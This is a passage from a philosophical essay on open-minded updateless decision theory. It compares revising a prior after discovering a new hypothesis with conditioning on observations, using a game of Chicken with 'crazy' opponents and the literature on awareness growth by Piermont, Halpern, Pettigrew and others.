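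The authors' side answered that the agent is no worse off than it would have been under complete awareness. If Alice had known about crazy opponents from the start and given them the same prior probability, she would have planned to swerve, and normal opponents would have exploited that plan too. Kokotajlo replied that the same excuse applies to ordinary exploitation. Someone who gives in to threats attracts them, and that person too would have wanted to give in if they had known from the beginning that they would be threatened.

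Clifton replied that Kokotajlo had described a different kind of foreknowledge. Clifton's claim was that Alice would have planned to swerve if she had been aware that crazy opponents were possible, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined her being sure that her opponent was going to dare. In the numerical version of the game, an Alice who is sure of the dare compares −10 with −1 and swerves at any value of p, just as the updater does. An Alice who is merely aware of crazy opponents compares −10p with −1, and dares when p is 0.05. The excuse that Kokotajlo offered on behalf of people who give in to threats would cover every act of surrender, while Clifton's condition covers only those with p above 1/10.

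Clifton also asked which agent Kokotajlo was objecting to. If he objected to a fully aware agent swerving when it gives crazy opponents a high prior probability, he seemed committed to saying that agents should never swerve, even when nearly everyone they might meet is crazy. If he objected only to the open-minded agent, he had to explain why, since the two agents act on the same prior once their awareness matches.

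Clifton replied that the proposal's benefit is that it lets an agent do what its more aware self would have planned. An open-minded agent can keep thinking of new possibilities even after an early commitment, because it tries to do what would have been best under the prior of its better-informed self. Other agents do have an incentive to influence its awareness, but Clifton held that they have an incentive only to tell it things it would have wanted to know at the outset.

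In Macé and colleagues' version of Chicken, most of this reply succeeds. With the same p, an Alice who discovers crazy opponents during the game and an Alice who knew about them all along follow equivalent policies and get the same payoffs against every opponent, so open-mindedness doesn't expose her to any loss that full awareness would have prevented. The loss comes from the existence of crazy opponents, or at least from her belief that there may be enough of them to worry about, because any agent that takes them seriously will sometimes swerve for an impostor.

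The claim about incentives is weaker, because it relies on a comparison with *full* awareness. An agent whose awareness has just grown is usually still unaware of other things, and an adversary can choose which possibilities to bring to its attention. One more kind of opponent, added here for illustration, is enough to show the problem. Suppose that some opponents are bullies. A bully swerves for anyone whose policy is always to dare, but rams anyone who would swerve, at a cost of 10. Suppose also that an Alice who had thought of everything would have given normal opponents a probability of 0.6, crazy ones 0.2 and bullies 0.2. Her two policies would then have been worth

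U(always dare) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −2,

U(swerve once newly aware) = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.8.

The fully aware Alice would dare. Now suppose that the dare makes the actual Alice think of crazy opponents, to whom she again gives 0.2, but not of bullies. She compares −2 with −1 and swerves. A normal opponent has benefited from making her think of only one of the two possibilities. Her fully aware self would judge that she would have been better off thinking of neither, because she would then have kept to her policy of daring. Clifton's claim about incentives is therefore true as Alice sees things when she swerves, but it can be false from the perspective of the fully aware agent, to whom the reply appeals.

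Alice will correct the mistake if she thinks of bullies before the cars meet, whereas a closed-minded agent would refuse on principle to correct it. But an opponent that can predict her thoughts will also know whether she is likely to think of bullies in time.

The reply also doesn't end the race Kokotajlo described, since agents still gain by being first to confront others with something they haven't thought of. Kokotajlo found it plausible that refusing to update on empirical evidence at least eases the problem, though he wished he understood clearly why. The table shows part of the reason. An updater yields to any normal opponent that dares, while the open-minded updateless agent yields only if, once it has thought of the new possibility, it thinks the possibility deserved enough weight at the outset.

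## Conditioning on an observation and adding a hypothesis

The two open-minded agents can act differently after the same discovery, so revising a prior is not the same as conditioning on everything one has observed. In Alice's case, there is also a short proof that conditioning the original prior, P₀, on any proposition she had conceived of from the start would not produce the revised prior, P₁.

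### Why a zero stays a zero

Take an agent who has conceived of two hypotheses, X and Y, and gives them 0.7 and 0.3. She is certain that one of them is true, so P₀(X or Y) = 1. She then thinks of Z, which is incompatible with both. Strictly speaking P₀ has no value for Z. If she extends it to Z without changing anything else, the value has to be 0, because X and Y have used up the whole of the probability. Now let her condition on any proposition E that has a probability above 0:

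P₀(Z given E) = P₀(Z and E) / P₀(E) ≤ P₀(Z) / P₀(E) = 0.

However long she goes on conditioning, evidence will only shift weight between X and Y. Their total will stay at 1 and Z will stay at 0. Alice's original prior gave normal opponents a probability of 1, so no matter what she conditions it on, the result will never give crazy opponents a probability of 0.05, or any other positive number.

Some theories of probability let an agent learn things to which she gave a probability of 0, and Piermont (2021) mentions several in *Unforeseen Evidence*. In one, the agent keeps a series of probability distributions and falls back on the next when events contradict the first. Others take conditional probabilities as basic, or use infinitely small numbers in place of zeros. A critic could use one of these theories to let Alice condition on the dare.

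But these theories deal with evidence that the agent thought impossible, which Piermont separates from evidence that she had never conceived of. An agent who gives an event probability 0 gives its negation probability 1, so she has thought about both, whereas an agent who has never conceived of the event has not conceived of its negation either. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, takes it as an axiom that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. He describes a potential investor who believes that a firm is profitable when it is in fact committing a sophisticated type of fraud. If the investor has never thought of that type of fraud, he has no opinion about whether it is present. If someone mentioned it, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out. Alice is in a similar position. A fallback distribution would help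 her make sense of the dare only if it already included crazy opponents, and then she would have been aware of them from the start.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

The proof relies on Z being incompatible with everything the agent took seriously before, which is not true of every new idea. Philosophers call it refinement when an agent divides a possibility she already had, and expansion when she adds one outside all her existing ones.

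*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* illustrates refinement with an example in which someone judges the politics of a person called Jan. They first assign probability 4/5 to Jan being on the left and 1/5 to Jan being on the right. They then realize that people on either side may be libertarian or authoritarian, which splits the two possibilities into four. They might now assign 3/10 to left-libertarian, 1/2 to left-authoritarian and 1/10 to each of the two possibilities on the right, which keeps the totals at 4/5 for the left and 1/5 for the right.

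As an example of expansion, suppose the person had instead started with probabilities of 1/2 for liberal, 1/4 for centrist and 1/4 for conservative. They then realize that Jan may be a leftist, which they count as none of the three. If they decide that this possibility should have had probability 1/5, the original categories must share the remaining 4/5, perhaps as 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The probability that Jan belongs to one of the original three has dropped from 1 to 4/5, and conditioning can never lower a probability of 1.

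In this example, conditioning the *new* probabilities recovers the old ones. If the person rules out "leftist", the other categories return to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as required by a rule that economists call reverse Bayesianism. The same holds for Alice. Suppose her revised prior gives 0.8 to normal opponents and 0.2 to crazy ones. Conditioning it on "my opponent is normal" restores her original certainty. Relative to the revised prior, a closed-minded Alice therefore ranks her policies as if she had learned that her opponent was normal, although she hasn't. So if either kind of updateless agent resembles someone who has conditioned, it is the one that refuses to revise its prior.

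A refinement isn't conditioning either. The original prior assigned no probability to "left-libertarian", so the new probability cannot come from conditioning that prior. But a refinement can leave all the old probabilities unchanged, and the agent can go on conditioning afterwards as before. This helps de Canson, whose defence of orthodox Bayesianism treats awareness growth as refinement. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks that orthodox Bayesians have no answer when someone meets a completely new possibility, because they treat all learning as updating prior beliefs. He divides awareness growth into two stages, awareness revision and belief extension, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the first before they can state a rule for the second.

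Adding crazy opponents is an expansion if Alice had allowed only for normal ones. If she had also allowed for "some other kind", adding them may be a refinement, and the argument from zero does not apply to her.

### Becoming aware and then learning

People often discover a hypothesis and get evidence for it at the same moment, so it is easy to mistake the two for a single change. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) treat becoming aware of a statement by learning that it is true as two changes: the person first becomes able to think about the statement, and then learns that it is true. Conditioning handles the second change, but the first can happen without the second. A mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time, and learns nothing else about it, may change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true, even though he has not learned that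 any event has occurred.

Their restaurant example shows the order of the steps. Inspectors grade restaurants from A to F, and each owner decides whether to put the grade in the window. A customer who knows the system can infer from an empty window that the restaurant did not get an A, because an A restaurant would have shown it. A customer who has never heard of the grades infers nothing. Suppose this second customer learns about the system and assigns a probability of, say, 1/5 to the restaurant having an A. He can condition on the empty window only after he has become aware of the grades, and doing so lowers that probability to 0. An open-minded updateless customer would also add the hypothesis about grades, but would not condition on the empty window when ranking policies.

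Halpern and Piermont's formal model also covers people who suspect that they have missed something but can't say what. The worlds that such a person considers possible contain "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for statements she has not thought of. When she becomes aware of a new statement, it replaces one of them. In a simple example, an agent is certain that she is in one particular world, which has two placeholders, one true and one false. She becomes aware of a statement p but does not know which placeholder it replaces. If she gives a probability of 0.3 to its replacing the true one, she now gives p a probability of 0.3. She has gone from certainty about one world to uncertainty between two, which she could not have done by conditioning on anything she had thought possible.

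This step still involves some conditioning. A new statement needs a placeholder to fill, and there is none in worlds where the agent had missed nothing, so the model has her rule out those worlds and rescale the others. Suppose she gave probability 0.9 to having thought of everything and 0.1 to having missed one thing. When she becomes aware of a new statement, the first probability falls to 0 and the second rises to 1. This can affect her beliefs about quite different matters. Halpern and Piermont describe an agent who is fairly sure that he understands a situation, sees somebody act strangely and concludes that the other person is irrational. When he discovers a fact he had missed, he thinks it more likely that the other person had a good reason.

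So the critic is right that someone who thinks of a new possibility also learns that her old list was incomplete, and in this model she conditions on that. But this is far less than conditioning on what she has observed. Alice's discovery rules out worlds in which her original list of opponents was complete, but not worlds in which the opponent swerves, which an updateless agent keeps in her calculation when she ranks her policies. If she originally gave zero probability to having missed something, Halpern and Piermont's rule doesn't apply to her, and they place no constraint on her new beliefs.

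### Piermont's criterion

Piermont proposed a rule, called extended Bayesianism, for how an outsider could tell whether someone's beliefs had changed reasonably when the person discovered new possibilities and received evidence about them at the same time. In his example, a patient knows he has one of three diseases, A, B or C, and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor telephones to say that, according to new research, C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2.

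The patient cannot condition on "not C2" yet, because he never had a probability for C2. He first has to divide the 1/4 he gave to C between C1 and C2. In Piermont's example, each gets 1/8. He can then rule out C2, which leaves a total of 7/8, and rescale. A rises to 4/7, B rises to 2/7 and C1 ends up at 1/7.

A person's beliefs before and after satisfy extended Bayesianism if some intermediate set of probabilities, covering the new possibilities as well as the old, meets two conditions:

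1. It agrees with the earlier beliefs about every event the person had already conceived of.
2. Conditioning it on the evidence gives the later beliefs. (This lapses if the earlier beliefs left no room for the evidence at all.)

If the person has discovered no new possibilities, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

An outsider can't observe the intermediate probabilities, and the patient may never have formed them consciously. Piermont therefore looked for a criterion that uses only the beliefs before and after. Let F be any event that the person had conceived of beforehand, and let E be any such event that the evidence leaves completely intact, with no part of it ruled out. The criterion is that

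- if F had a probability of 0 before, it has a probability of 0 after;
- P_before(E) × P_after(F) ≤ P_after(E) × P_before(F).

The second clause means that an intact event must not become less likely relative to any other event, so the ratio between the probabilities of two intact events must stay the same. The patient passes because he still considers A twice as likely as B, and A has become more likely relative to C, part of which the doctor excluded. He would have failed if he had come away thinking B more likely than A, because nothing the doctor said counted against A without counting equally against B. Piermont proves that beliefs meet this criterion exactly when they satisfy extended Bayesianism and the person did not previously consider the evidence impossible.

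This brings awareness growth into a broadly Bayesian theory by adding a step before the conditioning. The intermediate probabilities correspond to the revised prior, P₁, and the final ones are P₁ conditioned on the evidence. An open-minded updater goes through both steps, but an open-minded updateless patient would stop after the first and rank his policies by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. He could stop there only because the two steps are separate operations, so the theory does not support the critic.

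The match is imperfect because Piermont's intermediate probabilities have to agree with the old ones wherever those existed, whereas Macé and colleagues ask what prior the agent should have had, which might change some old probabilities too. Steele and Stefánsson would probably prefer the looser requirement, since they argue that growing awareness blurs the boundary between a person's old and new commitments. If Alice had conceived of "not a normal opponent" and given it a probability of 0, her revised prior would also break the first clause of the criterion. Piermont's weaker version of the criterion, which allows for expansions, requires only that the new beliefs fit the old ones once they are conditioned on the old set of possibilities. Alice meets this requirement because conditioning on "normal" restores her original beliefs.

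The criterion sometimes rules out very little. Suppose the patient had never thought about laboratories, and the doctor tells him that the hospital uses two and sent his sample to the second. Each disease now divides into a first-laboratory case and a second-laboratory case, and the evidence eliminates the first-laboratory cases. No old event is left intact, so the second clause has nothing to apply to. The patient may shift his probabilities for A, B and C as he likes, provided that he does not raise any from 0. Piermont compares this kind of evidence to a paradigm shift and thinks the theory should impose so little.

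Even in the original example, the earlier beliefs and the evidence don't determine the result. If the patient had divided C into 3/16 for C1 and 1/16 for C2, he would have ended with 8/15 for A instead of 4/7. Ordinary conditioning leaves no such choice, since anyone who conditions the same prior on the same evidence gets the same probabilities. Bayesians can therefore accommodate awareness growth in Piermont's sense, but the agent has to supply something that conditioning does not, which in this example is the division of C.

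### A modeller with a richer space

So far the critic has been limited to propositions that the agent herself had conceived of. An outside modeller who knows every possibility she will ever think of can use those too. Piermont proves that if the agent makes several discoveries in turn, and each change of belief meets his criterion, then conditioning a single prior over the final, most detailed set of possibilities reproduces all of those changes. In his example there are five possible states, and the agent gradually learns to tell them apart.

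| Stage | What the agent can distinguish | Her probabilities, in that order |
|---|---|---|
| First | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Second | {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5} | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Third | All five states | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The modeller gives states 1 and 2 a probability of 1/8 each and the other three 1/4 each, which matches the first stage. Conditioning on {3, 4, 5} gives 1/3 and 2/3, as in the second stage, and conditioning on {3, 4} gives 1/2 and 1/2, as in the third. The agent thought of new distinctions twice, but in the modeller's reconstruction she only conditioned.

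Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, offer an analogue in which even changes of preference become conditioning. Most decision theorists begin with a list of possible states of the world. Blume and colleagues begin with choices as someone might describe them, such as buying IBM shares if the broker recommends them and Google shares otherwise. A choice of this kind combines simple acts with tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. The person may be undecided between some options. If her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, a modeller can construct a set of states and outcomes, with probabilities and utilities, so that she prefers one option to another when it has the higher expected utility. (Where she is undecided, the modeller uses several probability distributions, and she has a preference only when they all agree.)

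Each constructed state specifies an answer to every test and a complete ranking of the options that is compatible with her existing preferences. The modeller can then represent two kinds of learning by conditioning. If she learns the answer to a test, he rules out the states with the other answer. If she makes up her mind between two options, which she may do without observing anything new about the world, he rules out the states whose rankings disagree with her decision.

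The theorems don't extend to Alice's change of plan, so a critic can't use them to treat it in the same way. The list of tests stays fixed, so nobody in the model thinks of a new question. Alice at 0.2 also gives up a preference for daring that she already had, whereas a person who makes up her mind adds a preference where she had none. In their conclusion, Blume and colleagues describe becoming aware of new tests as a part of learning that is not just conditioning, and they leave it to later work.

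The critic can, though, build a space for Alice directly, without the theorems, in which conditioning reproduces both of her plans. For illustration, suppose the modeller labels each possible world either "short list" or "long list". Under "short list", all opponents are normal. Under "long list", 80% are normal and 20% are crazy. He gives "long list" a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of a crazy opponent is then 0.02, so always daring is worth −0.2 and swerving is worth −1, and the agent plans to dare, as Alice did. When Alice thinks of crazy opponents, the modeller conditions on "long list". The probability of a crazy opponent rises to 0.2, the value of always daring falls to −2, and the agent swerves, as Alice does.

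The natural reply is that this space belongs to the modeller. Alice never gave crazy opponents a probability of 0.02. She had no concept of them, so she could not have used the modeller's prior to choose a policy at the outset. The same device could also reproduce a change of plan caused by a blow to the head, which nobody would call learning from evidence. Blume and colleagues themselves say that decision theorists don't claim their representations describe how people think.

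This reply is weaker than it looks, because an open-minded agent also ranks her policies by probabilities she could not have had at the start. A defender of open-minded updatelessness can't dismiss the modeller's prior as hindsight and still rely on the revised prior, which also depends on hindsight.

The agent can also construct some rich spaces herself. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) concerns someone who draws objects one after another, some of which may be new to her. The model describes the draws by which of them match, such as "the third object is the same as the first" or "the third is unlike both of the others." She can assign probabilities to these patterns before she has any idea what the objects are, and condition on them as the draws come in. Alice could similarly have assigned some probability to meeting a kind of driver she had never thought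 of. But she could not have worked out from this that she would lose 10 points by daring against such a driver, because the pattern doesn't describe what the new kind of driver does.

A better reply is that even if we grant the modeller his space, he may get the agent wrong if he conditions on everything that has happened. In the game, Alice thinks of crazy opponents only when she sees a dare. Suppose the long list contains 5% crazy opponents instead of 20%. If the modeller conditions on everything, including the dare, he rules out the worlds in which the opponent swerves. His model of Alice then swerves, as the open-minded updater does, but the real Alice dares if she is open-minded and updateless. To model her correctly, he has to condition on "long list" but not on the dare. Likewise, in the mugging discovered on the spot, he has to condition on the existence of such offers but not on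 the coin having landed tails.

The critic can therefore call both changes "conditioning" if the space is rich enough, but the two open-minded agents still differ in that space, because one conditions on both its discoveries and its observations while the other conditions only on its discoveries. For the objection to be more than verbal, the critic has to argue that no agent could have a good reason to treat discoveries and observations differently.

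### Leaving room for the unknown

Alice may also have had a richer space of her own from the start. Piermont points out that one can turn expansions into refinements by including a catch-all event for everything the agent does not yet understand, from which she carves out each new discovery. If Alice gives this event a positive probability, she can later think of crazy opponents without raising any probability from 0.

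Dagon, a commenter on Macé and colleagues' proposal, made an objection of this sort. Dagon argued that if Alice knows her model is imperfect, she should be somewhat more cautious, but this only means that she has a different, equally definite prior. She should use that prior to decide whether to commit, and needs no additional method for revising it. Dagon also appealed to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent cannot expect future evidence to shift her probabilities in a particular direction. If Alice expects to end up thinking crazy opponents more likely, she should already think them more likely.

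The authors agreed that Alice should include a catch-all and that it might save her from some bad commitments. But they answered that once she has thought of crazy opponents in particular, she must still decide whether to rank her policies in the closed-minded or the open-minded way.

Some numbers, again invented for illustration, show how the two can differ. Suppose that Alice gives normal opponents 0.85 and the catch-all, "some other kind of opponent", 0.15. She can only guess how she would fare against an unknown kind. Say she guesses that always daring would lose 4 points on average and swerving would lose 1. Then

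U(always dare) = 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−4) = −0.6,

U(swerve if the opponent dares) = 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × (−1) = −1.

She plans to dare. Later she thinks of crazy opponents and judges that they should have had 0.12 of the 0.15, which leaves 0.03 for kinds she still hasn't thought of. Always daring is now worth

0.85 × 0 + 0.12 × (−10) + 0.03 × (−4) = −1.32,

while swerving is still worth −1. An open-minded Alice changes her plan. She has not ruled anything out, normal opponents still have 0.85, and the catch-all and its new offshoot still add up to 0.15. The only difference is that she now knows what one of the "other kinds" would do to her if she dared.

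The conservation principle does not forbid this. When Alice guessed −4, she could just as easily have thought next of a harmless kind of opponent, so she could not predict which way her guess would move. The paper makes a related point about the version of the game without a catch-all, where Alice doesn't expect to find crazy opponents more likely than she first thought, because she is not aware of them at first. The principle limits what she can expect before a discovery, so it doesn't determine how she should rank her policies afterward.

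Dagon recommends that Alice stick to the first calculation, in which she chose to dare using a prior that allowed for her ignorance. This fits Dagon's other main claim, that in an ordinary game of Chicken the ability to revoke a commitment hurts a player because opponents will exploit it. An agent who follows this advice is a closed-minded updateless agent with a broader prior. She has not conditioned on anything, and she dares even after seeing the opponent dare, whereas an open-minded updater with the same prior would swerve.

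Dagon's objection therefore supports ordinary updatelessness, not the claim that open-minded updatelessness collapses into updating. If it succeeded, Alice would have no reason to revise her prior, let alone condition on the dare. Suppose she had been able to divide her catch-all into every possible kind of opponent, with the right probability for each. Her original and revised priors would then be the same, so open-minded and closed-minded updatelessness would recommend the same policy in every case. The updater would still differ from both, because it swerves at any dare.

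## How evidence can enter through the revised prior

If Alice had divided up her catch-all in advance, she would have decided how probable crazy opponents were before the game began. Instead, she decides during the game, as she watches her opponent fail to swerve. She sets her revised prior by what Macé and colleagues call her "current (post-awareness-growth) lights", and what she has seen may well have changed them. If the dare makes crazy opponents seem more plausible to her, and she lets that impression into her revised prior, she has learned from the dare without conditioning on it.

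This version of the objection is the hardest to answer because a critic can make it while accepting that adding a hypothesis differs from conditioning. It also explains how opponents could steer Alice, since each surprising thing they did would raise the probability she gave to whatever explained it.

The phrase "should have" can make it easier for evidence to enter the revised prior, because it can be read with hindsight. Someone who says after a race that they should have backed the other horse may mean only that the other horse won. In that sense, if Alice is now sure that her opponent is crazy, she should have given crazy opponents a prior probability of 1. Open-minded updatelessness excludes this reading by limiting her to what she knew at time 0, but she may find it hard to keep what she has learned since then from influencing the revised prior.

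### How far the prior has to move

Let P* be the revised prior that the definition requires. The dare affects P* only by bringing crazy opponents to mind. The updateless Alice ranks her policies by P*, while the open-minded updater ranks its policies by P* conditioned on E, where E is everything it has observed. Many other priors lie between these two, and Alice might use one of them while believing it is P*.

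Suppose the probability of crazy opponents under P* is 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Since a crash is ten times as bad for her as a swerve, she swerves once the probability passes 1/10, or odds of 1 to 9. Any influence that multiplies the odds by more than 19/9, about 2.1, therefore changes her decision. If the dare doubles the odds, the probability rises to 0.095 and she still dares. If it multiplies them by 2.5, the probability rises to 0.116 and she swerves. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 doesn't take much evidence, only an observation that is two and a half times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other.

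Even so, an Alice who swerves at 0.116 evaluates her policies differently from an updater. She compares −1.16 for always daring with −1 for swerving, and the −1.16 still includes the 88% chance that a normal opponent would have backed down. An updater takes the dare as given and compares −10 with −1.

An agent might also treat the dare as partly settled. Suppose Alice averages the value each policy has under P* with the value it has once she conditions on the dare, and gives the conditioned value a weight of w. Swerving is worth −1 either way. With p as the probability of crazy opponents under P*, always daring is worth

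(1 − w) × (−10p) + w × (−10).

At p = 0.05 this falls below −1 when w exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. The table shows how large each kind of influence has to be before Alice swerves.

| Crazy opponents under P* | Factor by which their odds must rise | Weight on treating the dare as settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.3 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 111 | 9.9% |

When crazy opponents are rare, the dare has to change Alice's opinion of her opponent a great deal before she gives way, so she can still deter normal opponents. Treating the dare as settled weakens deterrence far more. Even a weight of one tenth on the dare being settled is enough to make her swerve, however rare crazy opponents are, because a tenth of the loss from a crash is already as large as the loss from swerving. To show that open-minded updatelessness collapses into updating, a critic must show that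 the dare influences Alice in this second way. If the dare affects only her view of the opponent's type, it can change what she does without changing her threshold for swerving.

When an opponent's dare changes Alice's prior over opponent types, the change can also undermine itself. Suppose Alice had planned to dare. She reasons that a normal opponent would have foreseen this and swerved, so her opponent must be crazy. She raises her prior for crazy opponents and decides to swerve. But a normal opponent would have foreseen that too, and would have dared. If she is going to swerve, the dare is no evidence that her opponent is crazy, so she has no reason to raise her prior from 0.05, and at 0.05 daring is the better policy. An updater avoids this circle because it swerves whichever type it faces. However, the argument only works if the opponent predicts perfectly, and a driver with two seconds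 to think may stop before completing the circle.

In the mugging discovered on the spot, the agent has much more room for error about the coin. With h as the probability of heads if Omega plays its game, paying beats refusing as long as

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100,

which holds when h is above 1/101. Evidence would have to move the odds of heads from even to worse than 1 to 100 before the agent refused. An influence of 2.5, enough to change Alice's mind in Chicken, would leave heads at 0.29 and the agent would still pay.

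If the agent partly updates on the whole encounter, including the offer as well as the toss, it can update less before it stops paying. If it was certain from the start that Omega would make the offer, it pays as long as w is below 98%. If it gave the offer one chance in a million, paying was worth about half a cent at the outset but loses $100 once it conditions on having lost the toss, so a weight of about one in twenty thousand is enough to make it refuse. An agent that pays Omega however improbable the offer was must give almost no weight to its observation of the offer and the toss.

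### Ratios as a test

Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice consider how evolution produces opponents, and they cite work on how it might produce a preference for crashing. Whatever she knows about evolution also came from observation, but she knew it before the game, so she may use it. Under the definition, she has to separate what she knew at time 0 from what she has seen since. But if she has a hunch that crazy opponents are fairly common, she may be unable to tell when she formed it.

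In an appendix, they consider borrowing reverse Bayesianism, a rule for awareness growth proposed by the economists Karni and Vierø. Under this rule, an agent who becomes aware of a new hypothesis but learns nothing else must preserve the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses. If she thought A was twice as probable as B, she must still think so. The rule doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new hypothesis.

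Alice's case falls into that gap because she had only one old hypothesis, normal opponents, and so has no ratio to preserve. Suppose instead that she had known of two kinds of normal opponent, timid and bold, and thought timid ones three times as common. If she adds crazy opponents at 0.05, the other two get 0.7125 and 0.2375. If she treats the dare as evidence of crazy opponents and adds them at 0.3, the other two get 0.525 and 0.175. The ratio is three to one both times, so preserving it doesn't show that she kept the evidence out of her revised prior.

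The rule is more useful in the mugging, because heads and tails were old hypotheses and must stay equally probable. But it constrains only the coin's overall probability, so the agent also has to know that Omega's interest in a coin doesn't affect how the coin lands.

An agent's old ratios can change when nobody has observed anything new, so a critic can't use the rule in reverse and infer from changed ratios that evidence has entered. Richard Pettigrew retells a case from Anna Mahtani in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*. You are staying with your friend Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to it being the landlord. Since Bob is a tenant and the landlord isn't, you also give 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that Bob might share the flat with another tenant.

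If you preserve the ratio between "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant", the two must stay equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability 0, which can't be right. A more natural response is to give 1/3 each to Bob, the landlord and the other tenant. The probability of "the singer is a tenant" then rises to 2/3, and its ratio to "the singer is the landlord" goes from 1:1 to 2:1. This ratio changes even though you heard the singing before you thought of the other tenant and have heard nothing since.

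Mahtani's case is not a counterexample if the rule applies only to the agent's most specific original hypotheses, here Bob and the landlord, because the ratio of their probabilities is unchanged. Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. Someone gives probability 1/3 each to his friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then discovers that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He has no idea how common any of the four positions is, so he gives each 1/4. He now considers Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. He has no new evidence about Jan, and changes his probabilities only because he would have assigned the new ones if he had known of all four positions at the outset. Alice's revised prior is defined in almost exactly this way.

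An onlooker who applied Piermont's criterion would still suspect that he had learned something, because "conservative" has become less probable relative to "liberal" even though nothing has ruled out any kind of conservative.

A modeller could even describe the friend's change in probabilities as conditioning. Suppose he had learned something twice as probable if Jan is a liberal as if she is a centrist or a conservative. Conditioning on it would have moved his probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same totals he actually reached. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) studies when a shift in probabilities can be represented as conditioning within a larger model. Such a representation shows that the shift is consistent with learning, but it doesn't show that the person learned anything.

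This means the detector can miss evidence that went into the new hypothesis's share, and it can give a false positive when the agent has only redrawn her list of hypotheses.

A fixed procedure for setting the prior might do better. Macé and colleagues think a complete solution would supply a prior for any awareness state, perhaps by dividing probability equally or favouring simple hypotheses, although they expect the calculations to be too demanding in many cases. If the procedure uses only a list of hypotheses and what the agent knew at time 0, the dare cannot change the probabilities directly.

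The dare can still change which kinds of opponent Alice considers. Suppose she divides probability equally among them and already has twelve normal kinds in mind. If the dare makes her think of one crazy kind, crazy opponents get 1/13, about 0.08, and she dares. If it makes her think of two, drivers who dare by mistake and drivers who committed themselves in advance, they get 2/14, about 0.14, and she swerves. She would have arrived at the same prior if she had thought of the same fourteen kinds while waiting for the game to start, so the dare has not contaminated it in the sense the definition forbids. But the dare has changed what she does by directing her attention, and an opponent who knew her procedure could try to direct her attention. Procedures that depend less on how finely she divides her hypotheses would leave less room for this.

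### How much freedom Alice has

The case for a single rational response to a new hypothesis is weaker than the case for conditioning on new evidence. Pettigrew took six arguments for conditioning and asked what each would require if an agent's awareness grew but her evidence didn't. All six support conditioning on new evidence, but their requirements for awareness growth differ, and most of them require very little.

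Two of the arguments compare plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected results. An agent can plan for each possible observation because she can consider it before it happens. But she can't plan a response to a particular new hypothesis, since considering it would already make her aware of it. Without probabilities for how her awareness might grow, she has no expected results to compare, so these arguments don't restrict which probabilities she adopts.

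Another two require an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt later. Pettigrew thinks this constraint rules out very little, because for almost any change an agent makes, one can invent an opposite change that she would have made in other circumstances. For example, it would permit someone who gives Jan an even chance of being on the left to jump to 0.9 on thinking of one distinction and drop to 0.1 on thinking of another, since the two average out at 0.5.

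Under the remaining two, an agent uses her old credences to judge which new ones to adopt. When she divides a possibility she already had, they require her to keep all her old probabilities, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict because of cases like the four political positions. When she adds a possibility outside her old ones, they don't constrain her new credences at all, because her old credences didn't cover everything that might be true.

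Alice's discovery is of this kind if she had allowed only for normal opponents. She has a reason to give up her certainty. While she was certain, she would have paid $1 for a bet that returned $1 if her opponent was normal, and she can now see that such a bet could lose money but never make any. But any probability below 1 for normal opponents would remove the problem, whether 0.999 or 0.4.

Pettigrew explains why a new hypothesis is more likely than new evidence to make an agent abandon her prior. If several priors are rational, she has to follow hers only because she sees the world through it, and she may stop seeing the world that way. New evidence seldom has this effect, because she has usually considered in advance that she might receive it. A new hypothesis is unexpected, and may convince her that she set her prior using a faulty list of hypotheses. Usually she rethinks only part of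 her prior. In his example, someone who discovers a new political position may rethink her opinions about Jan's politics, but not about the number of white rhinos left in the wild. She can then choose a new starting prior over the longer list and, he suggests, condition it on her total evidence. The open-minded updater takes both steps, whereas the updateless Alice chooses a new prior but doesn't condition it.

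This freedom makes it hard to call Alice irrational, but also hard to defend her against the critic. None of the six arguments rules out giving crazy opponents a probability of 0.05, or giving them 0.2 with the dare fresh in her mind. If she says she should have assigned 0.2 all along, no general rule of rationality proves her wrong.

Philosophers who believe that a body of evidence permits only one rational set of credences are in a better position here. On their view, what Alice knew at time 0, together with her enlarged list, would fix a single correct prior, and the dare could change the prior she adopts only by causing her to make a mistake. They would still have to tell her what the correct prior was.

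### Hypotheses framed after the data

Scientists face a version of Alice's problem whenever they think of a hypothesis after seeing the results it is meant to explain. In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism for agents who take on new hypotheses partway through an inquiry. In one version, the agent reserves part of its prior for a catch-all hypothesis. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it some of that probability, then works out how well it fits the data so far. Such an agent conditions on everything it observes, so it corresponds to the open-minded updater.

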